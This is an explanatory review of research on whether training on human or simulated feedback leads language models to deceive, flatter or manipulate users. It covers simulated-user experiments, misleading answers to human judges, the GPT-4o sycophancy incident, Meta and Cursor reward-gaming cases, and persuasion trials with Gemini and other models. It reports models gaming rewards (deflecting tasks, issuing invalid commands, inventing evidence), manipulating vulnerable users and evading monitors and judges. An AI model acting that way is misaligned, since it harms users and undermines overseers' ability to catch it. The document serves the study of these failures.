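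None of these tests contains a gambler looking for permission or a note about a gullible user, so they could not trigger the manipulation the model had learned. An outside tester would have to guess the trigger, which could be as arbitrary as a favorite color. The company that trained the model could search its own training conversations for the behavior, but would find it only if its reviewers recognized it as manipulation.

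Adding ordinary safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harmful advice in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, which would have misled a developer relying on those scores into thinking the problem was shrinking.

Filtering the feedback was more effective. Before each training step, GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations and removed those it classified as harmful. The researchers tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. These filters often reduced harm, but none was best in every setting.

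In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The automated judge was well placed to catch deception, since it could see the failed booking and its instructions listed hidden errors as an example. It could check a false claim that a flight was booked against the record, but a question about the weather contradicts nothing, and a conscientious travel agent might ask it too. The judge could not easily object to any one of these remarks, even though the model made them to avoid a bad rating.

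The failure was different in the therapy and political settings. The judge recognized most of the harmful conversations, and the remaining ones looked fairly harmless. The model still became harmful, apparently because it kept learning from the borderline conversations that users liked best.

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained therapy model to write out its reasoning before it answered, which it had not done during training. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user. In some cases it reasoned openly about misleading the user for the user's own benefit, but it rarely stated a harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at an answer, so this doesn't show whether the model intended harm. It does suggest that a monitor looking for malicious plans would have missed much of the problem.

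### Does feedback training make wrong answers more convincing?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested trained models on real people. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The judges, 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, earned more for correct decisions.

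Training used automatic rewards in place of these judges. For the reading task, the researchers tried one preference model based on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another based on general votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing 2.4 simple tests on average.

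After training, people approved the models' answers more often, although the share of correct answers barely changed:

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

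The judges in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since guessing between two answers would be wrong half the time. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because in the programming task judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading models invented evidence even before training, but what they invented afterward was more relevant and persuasive. One trained answer included made-up economic statistics, and the judge cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so people relied more on their own tests. In one example, its incorrect program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

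Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes fooled people much less often than mistakes by the models trained on the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the cause was the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### What was wrong with the experiment?

Many researchers took these results as evidence that ordinary feedback training teaches models to mislead. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll, who also co-led the study of simulated users, planned to build on the work but found problems in the code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

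In both versions of the reading task, the preference model scored arguments without access to the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was correct and could reward only how plausible the argument sounded. The task-specific preference model had also been trained without the passages.

The model that answered the questions was also missing most of the text. The code cut passages so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. When the critics reran the original training, the resulting model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. Rewarding a model for sounding right when it has to guess encourages it to invent evidence.

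In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (word fragments). This may have encouraged the dense programs that judges found hard to read. But the critics didn't retrain the programming model, and they have said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect in that task.

They corrected and reran only the reading task with the general preference model. Both models now received the full passage, a newer Llama 3.1 replaced Llama 2, and the model gave its argument before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

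A further run weakens part of the critics' own explanation. They kept the newer model but removed the passages again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as they expected, but the "reward hacking" from the original setup, where the reward rose while accuracy fell, did not come back. In ICLR Blogposts, the critics attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but the change of model or instructions must have mattered too. Near-chance accuracy is also close to what Wen and colleagues had reported, since they claimed only that correctness failed to improve.

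The critics did not repeat the tests on people. Their corrected model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody knows how convincing those wrong answers were. Training could make a model more accurate while making its remaining mistakes more persuasive.

The original authors replied that they deliberately limited the preference model's information, because people with little time can't check a long text either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to avoid this. They maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

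Their first point has some merit, because raters often judge answers without reading the sources. But it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that had to answer, and the original paper mentioned neither choice.

The judgments of the 45 people still show that when a reward can't distinguish true claims from plausible ones, training on it can produce errors that people find harder to catch. But they no longer show that feedback training normally does this, because a competent developer would let the model read the passage it was being asked about. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on user feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products.

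A related experiment in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that feedback training made Llama-3-8B assert claims more often, especially claims to which the model assigned a low probability of being true. Deceptive claims increased more when the model had no information about a feature than when it had unfavorable information. So the training seems to have encouraged the model to fill gaps with confident statements more than to contradict information it had.

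### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a real product involved a new version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI normally rewards its models for several qualities, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. It believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

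Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had been discussing sycophancy as a risk for some time, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release measured it. Given the good results, OpenAI released the model despite the testers' unease.

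By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user tests look good.

One would expect this kind of failure from the earlier experiments on ratings. The trial in effect tested whether users liked a more agreeable chatbot, and they did. The people who noticed a problem were specialists who had spent a lot of time with the model and knew how the company wanted it to behave.

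The incident is weaker evidence about what caused the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison of the update with and without the new reward. It also said memory of past conversations could make sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI didn't report that the model treated vulnerable users differently, and it's unclear whether anyone checked.

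### Other products trained on user reactions

Meta ran the controlled comparison that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for the company's chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, which they did about once per 1,000 messages. The researchers built a preference model that predicted these hearts and combined it with existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to one of three versions, which differed only in how much weight the hearts received.

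| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The new versions were mainly more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The preference model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave appropriate refusals low scores, because users rarely give them hearts. The separate safety reward was meant to counteract this, but safety scores still fell somewhat.

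People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts therefore learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes several times in a row. This exploited the preference model's error about what caused the hearts, and there is no sign that it influenced users' judgment. Making people dependent would presumably involve keeping them talking, but these versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

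The researchers mostly examined tone, and they describe their methods as too coarse to catch finer changes. They did not measure whether users' beliefs or decisions changed, or whether certain people got worse advice. The trial shows that training on real reactions changes how a chatbot behaves. The visible effects were friendliness and a habit of saying goodbye, but subtler effects could have gone unnoticed.

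Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, uses customers' responses even more directly. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe updating their coding model as often as every five hours. The model found two ways to avoid bad scores. Cursor discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written.

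The clarifying questions resemble the booking model's remarks about the weather. Both may look considerate to the user, but they let the model avoid a task it might fail. Cursor noticed the problem because the share of responses containing edits was falling, and it changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such tricks harder to sustain, because people with work to do complain when it doesn't get done. That is plausible for software, where a customer soon finds out whether the code works. But someone who asks for advice about a friend has no comparable test, so a chatbot could keep a similar habit for much longer.

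### Did the models behave this way before feedback training?

Some of the behavior that researchers blame on human feedback is present before models are trained on that feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of small open models, from the original text predictor through each later stage of training. It measured how a user's wrong suggestion changed the probabilities the models gave to each option in multiple-choice questions.

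Counting how often a model changes its answer can be misleading, because the count depends on how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues therefore calculated the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one:

lead = ln(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer)

Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to its own answer and 30% to a suggested one, a lead of ln(2), or about 0.7, in log-probability. If further training makes the model more confident, at 90% and 5%, the lead grows to about 2.9. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1.5 would change the model's answer before the further training but not after, even though it influenced the model equally both times. The model would look less sycophantic after training only because it was more certain.

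Measured this way, every original text predictor already deferred to claims in the prompt. Each gave more weight to a professor than to a source described as unreliable, and later training changed how strongly the models did this but not how they ranked the sources. The models presumably learned from human-written text that professors are more often right.

Giving in to an objection had a different origin. When a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the original models mostly kept their answers. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often, even when it had been just as confident in them. When the user suggested a different answer, most of these models gave up high-confidence answers about as often as low-confidence ones, which looks more like compliance than reconsideration.

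Some of these versions had only learned to imitate example conversations and had not yet trained on anyone's preferences. Preference training therefore can't be the sole cause of the habit, although it may strengthen it. Earlier studies disagree about whether it does. Yao and colleagues cite one that found the habit grew mainly during preference training, and an older one in which feedback training neither increased nor reduced agreement with users' opinions. Their own tests covered only factual multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for flattery, personal advice or larger models.

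The effect of feedback training depends partly on this starting point. Shapira and colleagues show that training changes a behavior most when the model is uncertain whether to do it. If a model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes, it almost never endorses a false claim, so even a biased reward has very little to amplify. Removing the preference for agreement from the reward could stop training from making a model more agreeable, but the model would keep any deference it had already learned from text and example conversations.

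## How can a change in someone's beliefs or choices be measured?

A preference shift is the difference between what someone thinks after reading an answer and what they would have thought without it. A rating doesn't measure this, because it records only whether the person liked the answer. Researchers can't observe the shift in a single person, who either reads the answer or doesn't, so they compare groups.

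Suppose a city is considering a ban on cars in its center, and researchers secretly tell a chatbot to argue for it. Residents rate their support for the ban from 0 to 100, talk to the chatbot and rate their support again. Their average rises from 50 to 62. Other residents read a leaflet in favor of the ban instead, and their average rises from 50 to 57. The chatbot's added effect is 5 points:

(62 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 5

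Afterward, both groups rate their satisfaction at 4.2 out of 5. A preference model trained on those ratings would score the chatbot and the leaflet equally, because the ratings do not reflect the 5 points.

### Building a sound experiment

On its own, the 12-point rise would be a poor estimate of the chatbot's effect. Some residents might have become more supportive of the ban because they spent ten minutes thinking about it, or because of something in the news that day. Both influences affect the leaflet readers too, so subtracting their 7-point rise removes them.

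Comparing the chatbot with the leaflet also removes the effect of reading any argument for the ban, which may not be what the researchers want. Suppose another group reads about an unrelated subject and moves from 50 to 51. Relative to that group, the chatbot's effect is 11 points and the leaflet's is 6. The 11 points measure the chatbot's total effect on opinion, while the 5-point difference measures how much more it moves opinion than a cheap leaflet does. A neutral chatbot would be another useful control, because it would separate the effect of the hidden instruction from the effect of chatting.

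All of this depends on assigning people to groups at random. If residents could choose their group, those who enjoy a debate might pick the chatbot, and they might also be quicker to change their minds. Both groups could start at 50 and still differ in this way. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in characteristics that nobody measured.

Asking for people's views beforehand lets researchers account for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise. But people who have just given an answer may feel obliged to stick to it. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without this earlier question in six studies and found much the same effects either way. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research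 Applications*, ran a larger comparison with 13,163 Americans and found that asking beforehand shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average. It also cut the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, by a median of 49%.

The gain in precision is usually worth the shrinkage. If both figures hold, asking both before and after is more accurate unless the true effect is more than about four times its standard error. In the car-ban experiment, with 500 residents per group and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) of 25 points, the standard error would be about 1.6 points. The 5-point effect is about three times that, so asking both before and after would be more accurate. Putting more questions between the two measurements did not reduce the shrinkage in Jordan and colleagues' surveys.

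The researchers also asked people whether their view had changed since the earlier question. About 30% of answers had changed, but only 39% of the people who gave them reported the change correctly. Half said their view was the same, and 11% named the wrong direction. Some of those who reported no change may have been right, since people don't always pick the same point on a scale twice. But a survey that asked only "did this change your mind?" would have missed about half of the changed answers.

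Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for the ban could easily guess that the researchers expect more support for it. The leaflet helps because its readers can make the same guess. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2019) tested this problem by telling randomly chosen participants what the researchers were looking for. This did not change the results across five experimental designs and more than 12,000 people, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not change them consistently.

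The 2019 blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* reports Gaurav Sood's less reassuring explanation, which is that participants aren't paying attention. If he is right, the finding may not apply to a ten-minute chat, which is harder to ignore than a paragraph in a survey. In *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that good design normally deals with the problem in economics experiments. In the car-ban experiment, good design might mean hiding the question among unrelated ones and having half the chatbots and leaflets argue against the ban.

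Asking people to give up money is another safeguard, because they are less likely to do so just to be agreeable. The researchers could pay each resident a $3 bonus and invite them to donate part of it to a group campaigning for the ban. If the chatbot raised stated support but not donations, the change might be shallow, or the donation might be too demanding a test, since most people who support a policy never donate to a campaign for it.

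A follow-up a month later would show whether the effect lasts, but some people won't return. Suppose a quarter of the chatbot group found the conversation irritating, didn't change their minds and skipped the follow-up. The rest would show an average rise of 16 points instead of 12, so the chatbot's added effect would seem to have grown from 5 points to 9 even though nobody's view had changed since the first day. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to field experiments, suggests using the survey taken at the start to check whether people who drop out differ from those who stay. In this example, the researchers would also need the survey taken right after the chat, because the dropouts might have been like everyone else at the start. Extra surveys can drive people away, however, and *Balancing precision and retention in experimental design* points out that the precision they are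 expected to add is based on the assumption that they don't.

The last step is to tell people about the hidden instruction and ask for their view again. Suppose the chatbot group then drops from 62 to 58, while the leaflet readers, told who wrote their leaflet, stay at 57. In that case, people don't endorse most of the chatbot's added effect once they know how it came about.

If the chatbot group stayed at 62 instead, that would be only weak evidence of approval, as it was when book buyers kept their sponsored books. Some people may reject a good argument because they resent the trick, so a drop can mislead too. Researchers should also avoid arguing against the ban while they explain the trick. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues had a second AI rebut the first, so they couldn't tell how much of the later fall in belief came from learning about the deception and how much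 from the new arguments.

### Why small effects are expensive to find

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each of two groups is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect divided by the standard deviation. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The chatbot's 5-point effect is 0.2 standard deviations, so about 390 people per group would be enough. An effect a quarter of that size, 0.05 standard deviations or 1.25 points, would take about 6,300 people per group, or 16 times as many.

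Adjusting for people's earlier answers multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between their earlier and later answers. With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.36, so the experiment needs about 2,260 people per group instead of 6,300. If asking beforehand also shrank the measured effect by a fifth, from 0.05 to 0.04, the experiment would need about 3,530 people per group, still only a little more than half of 6,300.

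Researchers can also ask several questions about the same opinion and average the answers. According to *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025), an extra question helps most when the existing ones are unreliable. If half the variation in answers to a single question is random error, averaging four such questions would cut the total variation, and so the number of people needed, by 37.5%. Using 40 questions would cut both by only 49%, because the other half of the variation is real differences between people.

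An effect of 0.05 standard deviations can matter if a chatbot has many users. If opinions on the car ban follow a bell curve centered on 50, a shift of that size would move about 2% of people from one side of the issue to the other. For a chatbot with a million users in the city, that is 20,000 people.

### Gemini tested on 10,101 people

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues combined many of these methods to test the company's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran one study each on public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. People gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then either talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, turned over cards with short written arguments. Like the leaflet, the cards favored one side.

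Researchers gave two versions of Gemini a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one to use specific manipulative tactics and the other not to invent information or deceive anyone.

In the policy studies, participants discussed a current issue in their country, such as police use of facial recognition in the UK and US or farm subsidies in India. Afterward they could sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or a similar sum in local currency) to a campaign group. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their plan. In the health studies, participants compared two supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

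The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictional, but participants didn't know this until a debriefing at the end. The researchers barred people in the policy studies from leaving the browser window, so they couldn't look up the campaign groups.

The table shows the share of people who responded in the direction that Gemini or the cards favored. "Switched" means people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint. "Much stronger" means people who began neutral or in agreement and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

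| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: much stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: much stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
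| Health: much stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Both versions of Gemini outperformed the cards on every policy and finance outcome in the table except donations, where the difference was not statistically significant. In the health studies, the version told to manipulate got more people to switch than the cards did, while the other version was worse than the cards at strengthening views. The researchers also offered people in the finance and health studies a talk with a professional adviser, and about a fifth of each group accepted.

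Akbulut and colleagues conclude that Gemini was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but much of that ranking comes from differences in the control cards. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened views more often in health (59%) than in finance (49%). The cards strengthened views nearly as often as Gemini in health (58%) but much less often in finance (17%), so Gemini had almost no measured effect in health. The researchers acknowledge that the control material may explain some of the difference. The health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users, while the finance cards summarized analysts' opinions.

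Results also differed by country. Participants in India, for example, were more likely to act on their views about policy and health, even though fewer of them had strengthened those views. But the researchers combined the Gemini and control groups for these comparisons, so people in the three countries could have answered differently even if Gemini's added effect were the same everywhere.

### Did more manipulation change more minds?

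To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the sources around them. The judge model flagged at least one cue in 30.3% of replies from the Gemini version told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the version given only a hidden goal.

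Despite this, the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three subjects, they differed significantly on only 3 of 12 outcomes. This is the main evidence that higher propensity does not always bring higher efficacy. But given the margin of error, the 3-point difference in how many people switched sides on a policy could be anywhere from slightly below zero to almost 10 points, so the extra cues may have had some effect. And all three significant differences were in finance and health, where nobody counted the cues.

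User ratings barely reflected the extra manipulation. In the policy studies, people rated the two versions of the chatbot 4.25 and 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness, and 4.08 and 4.09 for enjoyment. For being balanced and objective, the version told to manipulate scored 3.50 and the other 3.70. With nearly 1,200 people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain that gap. Asking users about balance would therefore give a developer a weak warning that helpfulness ratings would not.

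The accuracy of the cue counts depends on the judge. On a set of clear examples labeled by outside experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the cues, and 92.8% of the replies it flagged contained one.

The judge did much worse on a harder set of replies that an earlier version of it had flagged. Two people labeled each reply, and the judge matched their labels only 57.3% of the time. On a small number of these replies, the researchers measured how well the judge and ordinary raters each agreed with experts, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge scored 0.15, and the ordinary raters did no better than chance, at −0.046.

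Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge understands the cues more consistently than ordinary raters do. They may be right, but 0.15 is still very low. The definitions are part of the difficulty. For example, an appeal to fear must exaggerate or invent a danger. When a chatbot says that facial recognition has put innocent people in jail, as one of the control cards did, the judge must decide whether the chatbot is overstating a real problem.

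When Gemini was told only to help a simulated user reach a decision, there was little manipulation to find, and the judge flagged just 1.9% of its replies. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is therefore probably real, even if neither number is exact. However, simulated users would have been a poor substitute for people, because the two rates were more than twice as high in simulated conversations, at 64.5% and 22.3%.

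In conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to move toward its position. They were more likely to move toward it when Gemini maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These results come from a later version of the paper, which corrects an error in how the researchers had filtered the data. Appeals to fear and guilt may backfire, or Gemini may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. The researchers didn't assign individual cues at random, so the correlations can't settle which explanation is right. They also tested many correlations without adjusting for the number of tests, so a few could be due to chance.

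The studies did not follow up with participants later or ask them after the debriefing whether they stood by their new views. King (2026) announced in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind was releasing the materials so that others could run the same kind of study, and another team could add both measures at fairly low cost. King also cautioned that behavior in these controlled settings does not necessarily predict behavior outside them.

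### What experiments on groups can't settle

Even a perfect version of the car-ban experiment would not show whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. The extra 5 points might have come from answering residents' questions about deliveries and disabled parking, which a leaflet can't do, or from making residents feel guilty about driving, and the averages would be the same in both cases.

Researchers can isolate a tactic's effect by changing one tactic at a time. They could give two groups the same facts but add an appeal to guilt for only one group. The difference between the groups' resulting beliefs or choices would then be the effect of that appeal. This works for tactics that someone has thought to test, but it doesn't show which tactics are illegitimate. It is also hard to apply to a misleading choice of facts, because changing which facts the chatbot mentions also changes how good its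 argument is.

The experiment also cannot show which people were affected. An average effect of 5 points could mean that everyone moved 5 points further than they would have with the leaflet, or that one person in ten moved 50 points further. A resident who went from 50 to 80 after the chat might have done the same after reading the leaflet.

In the policy results from Gemini, 49% of people who began on the other side switched after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 31% after reading the cards. So at least 18 in 100 switched with Gemini who would not have done so with the cards. The number could be as high as 49, if nobody who would have switched with the cards also switched with Gemini. At least a third of those who switched with Gemini did so because they talked to it instead of reading the cards, but the data don't show which ones.

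An experiment gives an average for each group, so its results are awkward to use in training, which needs a score for each answer. It can also miss an effect on a small group of vulnerable people. Suppose a chatbot moves 2% of its users by 50 points and has no effect on the rest, much like the models that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users. The average effect is 1 point, or 0.04 standard deviations, and detecting it without participants' earlier answers would take about 9,800 people per group. A researcher who could guess whom the chatbot was targeting could study those people separately and would need very few of them.

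## Does AI persuasion found in experiments carry over to everyday use?

For political opinions, only a small part of the persuasion found in experiments seems to carry over to everyday use. In paid text conversations, AI now changes people's minds more than champion debaters do. But when researchers had a chatbot covertly argue with its users for eight weeks, the users' opinions hardly changed. This result is less reassuring about manipulation, because people who rate answers or shop with a chatbot's help are in a different position from the users in that study.

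### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, three of them on opinions. UK adults rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

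The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten positions themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. AI still beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
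| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best online workers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their own past conversations. Their improvement was too small to rule out chance.

AI seems to persuade better than human debaters by supplying more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54-word replies. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share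 of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and Claude increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically 10 months after the conversation. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people who had talked to Claude were no longer detectably more generous than those who had talked to a canvasser.

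### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that supported a candidate in a national election. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that the chatbots moved Donald Trump's supporters almost 4 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. When the researchers asked people how they would vote that day, about one in 25 in the US and one in 10 in Canada and Poland had switched. For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

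About a third of the American effect remained after a month. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain cautioned that the participants were volunteers who knew they were talking to a chatbot in an experiment, and that nobody measured how they actually voted.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), an earlier review, seems to contradict these results. It pooled 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that AI was about as persuasive as people on average. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Because the review compared AI with human persuaders, this finding does not mean that AI had no effect.

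The average from Hölbling and colleagues is also out of date. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven tested a single written message instead of a conversation, and a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than static messages. The pooled results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to what a current model can do in conversation.

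### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In all of these experiments, the persuader addressed someone who had agreed to take part. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by randomly assigning 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

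The single open conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as covert persuasion, which shifted them by 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the open conversation produced a shift of 21 percentage points and covert persuasion a shift of 1. If the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the covert effect would be between 0.05 and 0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or about three times the estimate, but it would still be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

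The researchers assigned people at random and measured the same outcome in every group, so the gap must come from how much persuasion people received, what form it took and when they received it.

How many of the chatbot's arguments users saw depended on what they chose to talk about. Someone who used it only for recipes and spreadsheets would have seen none. If one user in 11 had received the equivalent of a full persuasive conversation and the rest had received nothing, the average effect would have been about 0.033 standard deviations, almost exactly what the researchers found. The average would look the same if everyone had seen the arguments and nearly everyone had overlooked or resisted them. Covert persuasion would be powerful but rare in the first case and weak in the second, and we can't tell from the average alone which is closer to the truth.

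A chatbot that hides its intent may also have to leave out the evidence that persuades people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, a chatbot with no instruction to persuade still lowered belief by 11.6 points when it could offer relevant facts and counterarguments, which was not detectably less than the effect of a chatbot trying to persuade. A chatbot told to persuade without evidence did much worse. A chatbot that slips its case into an answer about mortgages has much less room for evidence than one that can argue openly for a quarter of an hour. In the bookselling experiment, too, the chatbot that hid its intent lost much of its influence.

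A chatbot that merely informs people may not persuade them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear persuasive effect when researchers told a model to argue for one side, but none when it discussed politics in its usual way.

Timing probably explains some of the gap. The effect of a covert argument made in the first week had seven weeks to fade, while the open conversation came at the end. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36–42% of the effect remained after a month. If persuasion fades steadily at about that rate, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would retain roughly half their effect by the end, so fading could explain a twofold gap but not a tenfold one.

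The topic matters when comparing experiments. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Lin and colleagues' chatbots moved Americans' opinions on legalizing psychedelics by 10 to 14 points, far more than their opinions of the presidential candidates, presumably because most voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

### Is attention the real obstacle?

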